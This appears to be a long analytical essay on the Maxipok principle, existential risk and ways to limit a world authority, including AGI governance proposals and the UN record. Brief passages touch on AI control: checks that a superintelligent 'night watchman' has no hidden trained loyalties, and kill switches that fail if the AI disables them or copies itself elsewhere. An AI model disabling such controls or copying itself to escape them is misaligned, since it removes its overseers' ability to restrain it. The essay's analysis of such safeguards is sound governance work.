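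Value would be f(W), where W is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and f is a function, such as tanh, that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Suppose f is tanh, W is 3 without the world government, and the government reduces W by 5% to 2.85. Value then falls from 0.9951 to 0.9933, a loss of less than 0.2%. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would be worth more than that, so the government would be the better choice.

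For this to work, the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world were already close, the future could add little. A ceiling also makes the value of an act today depend on how well ancient societies lived and how many happy aliens exist, which seems absurd.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. The civilisation on the unspoiled Earth needs only one of the roughly 10^22 star systems that humanity could reach. If that civilisation is already near the ceiling, a future that filled all of those systems with suffering would be so much worse than utopia is good that even a minuscule chance of it would make human survival bad in expectation.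 Someone who accepted this view would have no reason to follow Maxipok and might want humanity to die out.

### Goods a thousand times better than the rest

The best use of resources may be vastly better than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi use the term "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium were more than a thousand times as good as the usual alternatives, a civilisation that didn't make it would be worth almost nothing compared with one that did.

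The evidence on whether extreme goods exist is thin and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that the most intense experience of their lives was at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so a large increase in the stimulus feels like a small one, and pleasure may work the same way. Neither finding is strong evidence about minds that nobody has built yet.

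They argue that Dichotomy would probably be false even if such goods existed, because different groups might divide the resources of space. If groups that produced valorium held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of the best possible value. Slightly increasing their share would slightly improve the future, without preventing any existential catastrophe.

A single world government makes Dichotomy more plausible, because its choices apply everywhere and so make the future more all-or-nothing. Many independent societies make middling futures more likely, since some would choose well and others badly. Maxipok is therefore a better guide in a world with one government than in a world with many. This is a problem for using Maxipok to decide whether to have a world government, because the rule's reliability depends on that decision.

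Finally, MacAskill and Assadi argue that nobody should be very confident about any of these questions. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one leaves plenty of weight in the middle. In the Strong World Government case, if Dichotomy means that the 5% loss does not happen, someone would have to be at least 80% confident in Dichotomy for the government to break even.

That calculation assumes the stakes are equal whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the best futures are far better under Dichotomy, it could dominate the decision even for someone who thinks it unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who gives extra weight to the view that the best goods are a thousand times better must also consider views on which they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better, and the most extreme view would always determine the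 decision. This is a persuasive reason not to let improbable views dominate, but it doesn't show how to compare stakes between moral theories, and MacAskill and Assadi admit that philosophers have no agreed method for doing so.

Maxipok could also hold if only extinction had lasting effects, and the earlier doubts about whether any regime could be permanent support that idea. But someone convinced by those doubts should aim only for civilisation to survive, a narrower goal than avoiding every existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

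### A weaker claim that may be enough

Much of this criticism may target a stronger claim than Maxipok's supporters need. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes no sense to call it true or false, and that people should instead ask how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules. A single case where it fails does not show that another rule would do better.

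He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. On this view, most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already try to prevent them. The weaker form allows for exceptions, such as a future in which a good civilisation and a bad one each get half the universe.

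If Cotton-Barratt is right, the 5% loss in the Strong World Government case is unrealistically small. A government that permanently increased authoritarian control might well destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and a follower of Maxipok would then reject it too. MacAskill's belief that present values are still very far from the best lends this some support, because if he is right, locking them in could destroy far more than 5% of the future's value.

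Under the weaker claim, Maxipok can still serve as a rough guide, but it is harder to apply. Its followers could no longer approve a world government just because it would stop terrorists. They would first have to judge which of the government's effects might be permanent and how much harm each would do, which is most of what MacAskill and Assadi want people to do.

Cotton-Barratt's complaint that they give too little practical guidance is also fair. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions, keeping power over AGI spread out, temporarily banning claims on space resources and making major treaties expire unless members renew them, but they do not show that pursuing these aims would do better on average than concentrating on preventing catastrophe.

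### Invented numbers

Both percentages in the case are assumptions. Scientists might eventually estimate the risk of a bioterrorist attack to within a factor of ten, but even that would be too rough, because a risk five times higher would erase the world government's disadvantage. No observation could show that a world government had made all future civilisation 5% less valuable.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a broader version of this complaint. They argue that expected-value calculations are least reliable where people know little about the probabilities, and that numbers can make personal intuitions look objective. They cite Bostrom's calculation that if there is even a 1% chance of 10^54 future people, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives.

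Such enormous populations make extinction worse, but they make a permanent loss of diversity worse by the same factor, so they do not affect whether a world government would be worthwhile. That depends only on how much risk it would remove, what fraction of value would be lost, and the chance of getting that value back.

Even the direction of an effect may be unknown. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that people disagree about whether slowing AI down or pressing on with it would reduce existential risk. If nobody knows whether Px is larger than Pb, precise arithmetic does not help. MacAskill and Assadi can use invented numbers because they need only a possible case to show that Maxipok can fail, but such numbers would be a poor basis for founding or rejecting an actual government.

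### Dangers the example leaves out

In the example, the world government removes a risk and adds none, but real governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they kept. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and that its provisions broadly underpin today's surveillance network. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the severity of the disaster. Governments could use the fear of human extinction to justify far greater powers than they could for terrorism or floods.

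The formula can include this danger. Suppose the government has a chance s of turning into a permanent tyranny worth nothing. With the original 1% risk, it was already the worse choice, and any tyranny makes it worse still. If it removed a risk of one in six, it would break even when

0.95 × (1 − s) = 0.83,

which makes s about 12%. MacAskill's loose estimate of 10% for one ideology gaining lasting control this century is close to that limit. His estimate was about the world as it is, and a world government could raise or lower the chance. But it shows that a danger of ordinary size, by the standards of this debate, could use up almost all of the benefit of removing a very large risk.

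### Rights and high stakes

Many people would say that governments may not trade away their citizens' freedom, whatever the benefit. On this view, constant surveillance of innocent people wrongs them even if it makes the future better on balance, so treating that wrong as a 5% deduction misrepresents it.

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out the usual reply, which they call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument. It holds that when the stakes are very high, as in a war or a natural disaster, the consequences outweigh other moral reasons. Choices between institutions that affect the long-term future have stakes this high because they affect trillions of lives or more, so consequences should largely decide them. Even the libertarian Robert Nozick left open the possibility of overriding rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors".

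Some moral theories reject the claim about stakes. According to some, many small harms to different people can't add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. According to others, failing to bring future people into existence isn't bad for anyone. Under this second kind of theory, the trade is still a bad one if the 5% loss falls evenly on everyone alive today, because each person would give up about 5% of the value of the rest of their life to avoid at most a 1% chance of losing all of it. But someone who cares only about people alive now would have little reason to count a danger that returns for ten centuries, and so would lose one of the best arguments for the government.

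Legitimacy is harder to trade for safety. A state is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which many theories base on consent, fair democratic procedure or laws that all reasonable citizens could accept. The philosopher Ross Mittiga claims that a great enough emergency, such as climate change, can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate. Barrett and Schmidt reply that few theorists think a state can earn the right to rule just by doing enough good. They also warn that a permanent state of emergency invites abuse of power and totalitarian takeover.

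An absolute ban on sacrificing rights for safety is hard to defend when the alternative might be everyone's death. But the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument offers only limited support for strong world government. It can justify violating rights only if the violation is necessary, and high stakes give no reason to monitor everyone if monitoring laboratories would be enough. High stakes also don't favour survival over liberty when the loss of liberty would be permanent, because the whole future is then at stake either way.

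### Who decides what counts as a loss

Cremer and Kemp's deepest objection is that defining existential risk by the loss of future value builds one group's ethics into what looks like a science. They call the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that humans will develop into something better, the aim of maximizing total wellbeing, and the belief that effects on the far future are overwhelmingly important. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would accept this combination.

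The definition affects which futures count as disasters. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would belong on the same list as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find that classification bizarre, and some might choose to live in such a society.

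Ord tried to avoid this problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined until a long reflection had settled what it was. Cremer and Kemp answer that anyone who wants to prevent a permanent dystopia in the meantime must already have decided what a dystopia is.

Cremer and Kemp propose to study extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethical question of which futures are good. In the Strong World Government case, experts on pathogens and terrorism could work on the 1%, but they would have no special authority over the 5% loss. A liberal might put that loss at 50%, while someone who valued order above variety might see no loss. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate about such choices, for instance in assemblies. They expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than a small circle of experts.

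Public deliberation would reveal disagreements that a single percentage doesn't show, but even a fair and thorough debate could end in a vote for a permanent government.

In place of Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that do occur. The objection applies here too, because people with different values will disagree about what counts as an improvement.

Governments would need less agreement about values if they had options besides an authoritarian world government and doing nothing. Suppose that inspecting laboratories removed four fifths of the 1% risk and reduced the future's value by 0.1%. The result would be 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.997, which is better than either option in the original case. Even people who thought the true loss was 0.5% could support inspections, because the result would still be about 0.993.

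## Limiting a world authority to preventing catastrophe

Laboratory inspections are better than an authoritarian world government only if the inspectors inspect only laboratories. Governments that want a world authority only to prevent catastrophe need ways to limit it to that task. Most of the available methods are old, but writers on AI have recently adapted several for draft treaties and proposals.

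### A narrow mandate

Limiting a world authority to one listed task mainly protects political diversity, because it leaves officials little power to make member states alike. It can also make the authority better at preventing catastrophe. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* gives the example of international nuclear inspection. If activists used the inspectors to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the inspectors would lose credibility, and Iran might acquire nuclear weapons without any gain for feminism.

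A narrow mandate fails when officials or judges read the listed task broadly. The US Constitution lists the powers of the federal government, and the Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states and the people. The essay blames Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression to override this limit, but the courts helped, without any change to the Constitution's wording. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's power over commerce between the states allowed it to limit the wheat an Ohio farmer grew for use on his own farm. The judges reasoned that many farmers doing the same would affect the national market.

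Many Americans welcomed the wider powers, so a growing mandate is not always bad. But the American example also counts against the essay's argument that urgency is a reason to keep a mandate narrow, because in that case urgency widened the mandate. An authority that exists to handle emergencies would always have one to cite as a reason for wider powers.

### An agreement without contested values

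States that disagree about human rights can still agree that AI should not destroy civilisation. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes an organisation based on this shared aim. Its founding agreement would leave out human rights and every other contested value. The organisation would monitor the development of AGI, set basic safety requirements and respond when an AI system behaved dangerously.

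She proposes giving it some power through a central register of the most capable application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses an AI model. Companies would have to sign a contract before offering one. Member states would enforce the rules, and anyone who broke them could lose access.

This approach mainly helps prevention, because rival governments could all agree to it. It also protects political diversity in one respect, since no member has to accept another's constitution. Bayer cites technical bodies such as the IEEE, which sets engineering standards, as evidence that organisations cooperate better when they do not discuss values. That evidence has limited relevance to a world authority, because a standard for wireless networks rarely threatens anyone's hold on power.

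The agreement could fail citizens by not covering their rights. A government that enforced the rules at home could cut off a dissident's access to AI and call it a safety measure. Bayer accepts that some states might use the system for other purposes, and suggests regional agreements to prevent this. Those agreements would have to include some of the values the main one leaves out.

The organisation could also fail to prevent a catastrophe because, as Bayer concedes, an AI without a registered connection could still act through people. She also hopes that the organisation will later take on other goals through optional protocols. States can refuse these protocols, but a state that joined only to prevent catastrophe may suspect that the narrow agreement was a way to get it to join an organisation with wider aims.

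### Expiry clauses and the example of Intelsat

An expiry clause ends an authority's powers on a set date unless the members renew them. A milder version is an interim agreement, whose members promise to negotiate a permanent one later. Both protect diversity by giving later generations a chance to correct the founders' mistakes. They can also help prevent catastrophe, because governments sign more quickly when the terms are temporary.

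Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines an interim agreement that its members later replaced. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, so in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

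Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. A cap on the votes of new members kept the American share from falling below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5% of the votes from other members, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

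Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, under an agreed procedure |

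Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought uses Intelsat as a model because it shows that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat also shows how the United States could keep most of the control while its allies had real influence over a few decisions. The interim agreements came quickly, only two years after the American law that started the project, partly because the United States negotiated with a small group and left the hardest questions for later.

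The comparison is weakest on whether the leader's advantage will last, which matters most for lock-in. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence that it expected to lose anyway. With AGI the lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence. The United States might also promise to do so and break the promise, since the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. A renewal date therefore protects the other members only if they still have some power when it arrives.

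Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The draft requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AI progress were as fast as Forethought fears, five years after AGI would be much too late. Members would have more bargaining power if they renegotiated before AGI, for example when AI reached an agreed level of capability.

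Expiry dates meant to limit an authority's power can also end the protection it provides. Suppose a ban on making pandemic pathogens comes up for renewal every ten years and has a 95% chance of passing each time. Its chance of surviving ten renewals is about 60%. Governments could avoid much of this risk by making the ban permanent and letting only the intrusive powers expire, such as the right to search laboratories without notice.

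### Weighted and fixed votes

Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others, mainly helps prevent catastrophe, because powerful states are unlikely to join a body in which tiny ones can outvote them. Keeping the weights fixed protects political diversity by stopping one society from taking control through rapid population growth.

Suppose a world authority has three members. Alba has 60 million people, Boreal has 30 million and Cora has 10 million. Cora then starts to create digital citizens (AI minds with the right to vote), and its population doubles every year. After four years it has 160 million citizens, or 64% of the total.

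| Voting rule | At the start | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | Boreal and Cora, with 40% of the people, can outvote Alba | Alba and Boreal, with 36% of the people, can outvote Cora |
| Votes by current population, simple majority | Alba decides alone | Cora decides alone |
| Fixed weights of 60, 30 and 10, two-thirds majority | Alba needs one partner | Alba needs one partner |

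With one vote per state, each citizen of Cora initially has six times the voting power of a citizen of Alba. The gap between real countries is much larger, since each person in a state of 3.4 million would have about 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. Allocating votes by current population removes this inequality but rewards the state that adds citizens fastest. Alba and Boreal could keep their influence only by creating citizens as fast as Cora, even if no one thought this was a good idea.

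Fixed weights prevent that race, but they gradually become disproportionate. By the fourth year, 64% of the citizens have 10% of the votes. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, recommend weights that are roughly proportional at first and then fixed, and they admit that these could become very disproportionate. Members could update the weights at each renewal, but then every state would have a reason to grow just before each renewal. Limiting how much a weight could change at one renewal would reduce this incentive.

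The Intelsat for AGI proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI should follow or when to release a model, require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The other founders hold 15% between them, which gives the founders 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

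This check could fail because companies can buy up to 23% of the equity but cannot vote. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to about 68%, giving the United States two thirds of the votes by itself. Only the need for the founders' consent would then restrain it, and the draft treaty's voting clause omits that requirement.

### A coalition of democracies

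Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes starting with nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later with less influence. The series explains that restricting foreign influence to a few decisions makes the plan easier for the United States to accept.

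MacAskill and Hadshar give reasons, which they hold only weakly, for preferring a coalition of democracies to a body of all states. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a global democracy, and might build AGI alone if others insisted. The gain in representation from including everyone would also be fairly small. Going from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to everyone alive multiplies it by only about 80. But this comparison doesn't measure diversity of views, which could still be narrow in a large population spread across a few similar countries.

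The most controversial reason given comes from a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out the survey in spring 2023. Its report *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries, well below the 64%, with results ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. A median counts each country once, while the 64% may be an average weighted by population, though this is only a guess. If it is, India alone would contribute about 35 of the 64 points.

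The survey also does not cover countries whose governments a coalition of democracies would exclude. According to Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024), all 24 countries surveyed had at least some elements of representative democracy. Pew did not ask people in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. Excluding countries with high support for strong leaders would rule out India and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections. It would also raise doubts about the United States, where Balachandran's *85% of Indians surveyed by Pew Research Centre backed authoritarianism* reports 32% support.

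Approving of a strong leader does not mean rejecting democracy either. In the same survey, majorities in every country called representative democracy a good system, with a median of 77%. When Pew Research Center asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than about 1% in any country proposed replacing it with an undemocratic system.

A better reason to exclude autocracies is that governments cast the votes, and an autocrat's vote may represent only the autocrat. If the authority might acquire general powers, excluding autocrats also reduces the risk that they will use those powers to abolish freedom everywhere. But the nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population and don't include large democracies such as India, Brazil and South Africa. The body would therefore protect diversity within free societies while giving a narrow group of rich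 allies control over decisions that affect everyone. Forethought calls this unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to share control at all.

Excluded governments that expect the project to dominate them might also steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its data centres. Forethought therefore proposes offering benefits to any country that does not attack members or train powerful AI without permission. Such a country would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

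The benefits give outsiders a reason to cooperate, but a promise from a body that might become far stronger than they are gives them little protection. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the promise if they could inspect the project or controlled something it needed, such as chip factories.

### A right of exit

A right of exit can belong to people, as in Nozick's framework and the Archipelago, or to states. When states can leave an authority, its officials have a reason to treat them well. Both rights mainly serve political diversity.

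A state that leaves the authority can ruin prevention, while people who emigrate do it little harm because they do not take their country's laboratories with them. If 193 states belonged to an authority and each had a 0.1% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that at least one would leave within ten years would be about 85%. One departure might be enough to defeat a ban on pathogens that could kill billions.

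States could instead have the right to leave the institution but remain bound by the ban. The Intelsat for AGI plan comes close to this, since a country can stay outside, keep its own government and still receive benefits, provided it does not train powerful AI without permission. This preserves more diversity than compulsory membership, but it binds countries to rules they cannot vote on. They could reasonably ask for a say in the ban, even if they wanted no other part in the project.

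Being able to leave also means little if there is no alternative. If one AI project controlled most of the world's economy, a country that left its board would still be subject to its power.

### Several centres of authority

Political theorists call a system with several overlapping authorities polycentric. One body might inspect laboratories, another might monitor AI, and a court might review both. This arrangement helps preserve political diversity by making it harder for one group to capture the whole system, and it can help prevent catastrophe if one body notices what another has missed.

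*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a polycentric system for AI that borrows from federalism and the separation of powers. It treats some advanced AI systems as a new centre of power alongside people, states and businesses, and each of the four would restrain the others. But the proposal is limited to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances require a government that can share power. A world authority that included one-party states could not assume that all its member governments can do so.

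Requiring more bodies to approve an action makes power harder to abuse, but it also makes it harder to respond to a real danger. Suppose there are five bodies, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of rejecting a necessary one.

| Approvals required | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
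| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals protects much better than relying on one body with a 10% chance of each error, but this depends on the bodies making mistakes independently. MacAskill and Hadshar use a similar model to argue for a coalition. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the AGI project autocratic, and four leaders would have to agree, the chance falls to 0.16%. But if one crisis had a 5% chance of turning all four authoritarian together, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times as high.

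A commenter on the essay gave a reason to expect that several democracies could fail at once. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so voters might treat every national election as a contest for control of the global project. The democracies could then behave like one electorate. An authority would be safer if its parts had different kinds of members, such as judges, elected governments and randomly chosen citizens, because they would be less likely to make the same mistake.

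### A superintelligent night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an AI alignment researcher, proposes making an artificial superintelligence (ASI) responsible for preventing catastrophe. The name comes from the night-watchman state, another term for Nozick's minimal state. A leading country or a coalition, perhaps the United States and China together, would build the ASI, which would keep the peace between states and leave ordinary crime to national governments.

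The watchman would look for signs of invasions, genocides and large bioterrorist attacks. For example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia persisted, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. The watchman would also stop others from building an AI that could overpower it, while improving its own abilities so that other AIs could safely become more capable too.

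The major powers would agree on the watchman's instructions beforehand and check that nobody had trained hidden loyalties into it. A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases. The major powers could later decide by consensus to change the watchman's duties or retire it. The proposal is meant to serve both aims, because the watchman would prevent catastrophe now and leave larger decisions, such as whether to form a world government, to people with more time and better advice.

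One reader objected that the watchman would come close to global authoritarianism, which is itself an existential risk. To do its job, the watchman would have to control access to space, monitor AI training, hold a monopoly of force, and watch people closely enough to detect plots against it. Another reader suggested having the surveillance software erase everything except evidence of banned weapons, but a third replied that people would have little reason to trust such a promise.

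Democracies use monitoring and a monopoly of force, so these alone do not make a government authoritarian. But citizens of a democracy can vote out the people who control the police, and soldiers can refuse orders, whereas nobody could resist the watchman if its instructions were wrong. Because retiring it would require a consensus, one major power that benefited from it could keep it in place indefinitely. The proposal also assumes that developers can already make a superintelligence do what they intend, and none of these safeguards could work otherwise.

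The watchman's mandate is also wider than it seems. A watchman that banned invasions would have stopped Vietnam from ending Khmer Rouge rule in 1979. Since it also has to prevent genocide, it would itself have had to intervene in Cambodia, and someone would then have had to decide who governed the country. The proposal further requires it to block early claims on space, other kinds of lock-in, and "underhanded negotiation tactics", a phrase that could cover much ordinary diplomacy. The watchman would be easier to justify without this last duty.

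The proposal allows for separate American and Chinese watchmen that oversee each other. This would reduce the danger of a single tyrant, but the two might disagree about Taiwan, and each would be strong enough to start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

### Who decides what counts as catastrophic

Mandate creep, the gradual growth of an authority's powers beyond its original task, is hardest to prevent when the authority interprets its own mandate. In Forethought's draft treaty, members may not train an AI with more than 10^27 computing operations unless the organisation approves. The organisation can change this threshold by itself, and it has a good reason to lower it, because better algorithms allow developers to build the same AI with less computing. But a lower threshold would also bring more companies and universities under its control. Changing the threshold is not on the draft's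 list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do it alone with its 52% of the votes.

One way to limit a world authority to preventing catastrophe is to list the activities it can forbid, such as making certain pathogens. A closed list is hard to apply to other activities, but it misses dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which worry Bostrom most. A general ban on anything that might devastate civilisation would cover those dangers, but almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to a disaster. Officials would have to decide how large a chance was too large, usually without good evidence.

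A compromise would be a closed list of dangers the authority may restrict, with temporary additions. The authority could restrict a newly discovered danger immediately, but the restriction would end after six months unless two thirds of the members voted to keep it. An independent court could cancel the restriction sooner if the danger did not meet the agreed definition.

The court would need judges whom the authority could not appoint or dismiss. Even independent judges may interpret a mandate broadly, as the American wheat case shows, so members should also be able to overrule a decision that expanded the authority's powers. Members should not be able to expand those powers by the same simple vote, because a temporary majority could then use the authority against everyone else.

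Any power to overrule the authority also has to work when the authority refuses to obey. Forethought's proposal would give the leaders of every founding country a switch that can shut down the AI project's data centres. It would also split the encrypted AI models among these countries, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of them. These controls would do more than a court order to restrain a project that broke the rules, provided the AI could not disable them or copy itself elsewhere. But one frightened or hostile government could also shut down a system that was protecting everyone.

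## What the United Nations system shows

Since 1945, the United Nations Charter has given China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States a veto in the Security Council, the only UN body that can order every state to act against a threat to peace. The five have had opposed political systems for most of that time, so their record is the longest test of whether such states can share authority to prevent catastrophe.

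### Equal members and the domestic exception

The UN Charter sets very few conditions on how a member governs itself. Article 4 opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and can carry them out, and Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. The founding members included liberal democracies, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Saudi monarchy. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost anything but on most subjects can only make recommendations.

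Article 2(7) of the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace. A state's right to live by its own laws therefore holds only until the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, and the Charter doesn't define such a threat.

The Security Council has used its freedom to decide what counts as a threat to peace. In 1966 it ordered sanctions against Rhodesia's white minority government, and in 1977 it banned arms sales to apartheid South Africa, although both governments said their racial laws were their own affair. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Few people now regret any of these decisions. Still, the Council's mandate is narrow only in practice, because its members have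 usually failed to agree on using it more widely.

### From a threat to a binding order

A danger becomes a binding order in several steps:

1. A state, the General Assembly or the Secretary-General brings the danger to the Council. Nine of its fifteen members can put the matter on the agenda, and nobody can veto this.
2. The Council may investigate or recommend a settlement. Permanent members can veto either, but a state that is party to the dispute has to abstain.
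3. Under Article 39, the Council decides that a threat to the peace exists. The veto applies, and the duty to abstain no longer does, so a permanent member can vote on its own case.
4. Under Article 41, the Council can order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport or communications. The veto applies.
5. Under Article 42, it can use force if those measures have failed or would fail. The veto applies again.
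6. Articles 25 and 48 oblige members to carry out what the Council has decided.

A Security Council order needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine, with eleven members in favour and three abstaining.

Whether the veto blocks a necessary order depends on the target. A permanent member will always veto an order against itself, but all five may support one against terrorists. In 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The resolution is close to the kind of narrow authority MacAskill wants, because it binds democracies and dictatorships alike on one subject. But the committee that oversees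 it has no inspectors and only reviews what states report about themselves.

The Council also has no army. Article 43 requires members to sign agreements that would put forces at its disposal, but none ever has. When the Council decides to use force, it has to authorise states that volunteer their own troops.

The UN's founders accepted the veto because the great powers would not have joined without it. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, never had the United States as a member, and Germany and Japan announced their withdrawal in 1933. No permanent member has left the UN. Universal membership is very valuable for preventing catastrophe, but to get it the founders exempted the states most able to cause one from enforcement.

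### Smallpox, nuclear material and biological weapons

Most of the UN's work against catastrophe happens outside the Council, in agencies and treaties that deal with one danger each.

| | Smallpox eradication | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | End one disease | Check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them | Ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons |
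| Verification | House-to-house searches, then certification by international commissions | Audits, cameras, seals, samples and inspections | Annual reports by members about themselves |
| Result | 10 to 15 million cases a year in 1967, none since 1978 | Nine nuclear-armed states, one of which joined the treaty and left it | Nearly 190 members, including one that secretly built the largest programme in history |
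| Asked of members' political systems | Admit health workers and report cases | Give up the weapons and admit inspectors, with five states exempt | Enforce the ban at home |

The smallpox campaign began with a Soviet proposal in 1958, soon after the Soviet Union returned to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign from 1967, and Soviet factories supplied more than a billion doses of vaccine. Teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating everyone. An international commission certified a country only after searchers had found no cases for at least two years. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and a laboratory leak in Birmingham, England, killed one more person the following year. The whole campaign cost about $300 million.

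Governments did not have to change how they ruled to eradicate smallpox. China eliminated the disease on its own while still outside the WHO. Individuals had less choice, and in parts of India and Bangladesh vaccination teams used force on people who refused.

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, it left a visible rash, and no government gained anything by hiding cases for long. The commissions certified only that the disease had gone. Soviet scientists kept growing the virus for the weapons programme that Jebari and Adler describe. Their weapon became more dangerous when the campaign succeeded, because countries stopped vaccinating.

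Nuclear inspectors face governments that may want to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the UN, checks the promises that states without nuclear weapons make under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Its basic method is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

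The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1%. Its records could then be off by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if nothing had been stolen. This is why inspectors also use cameras, seals and samples.

None of these methods finds a plant that a state has not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

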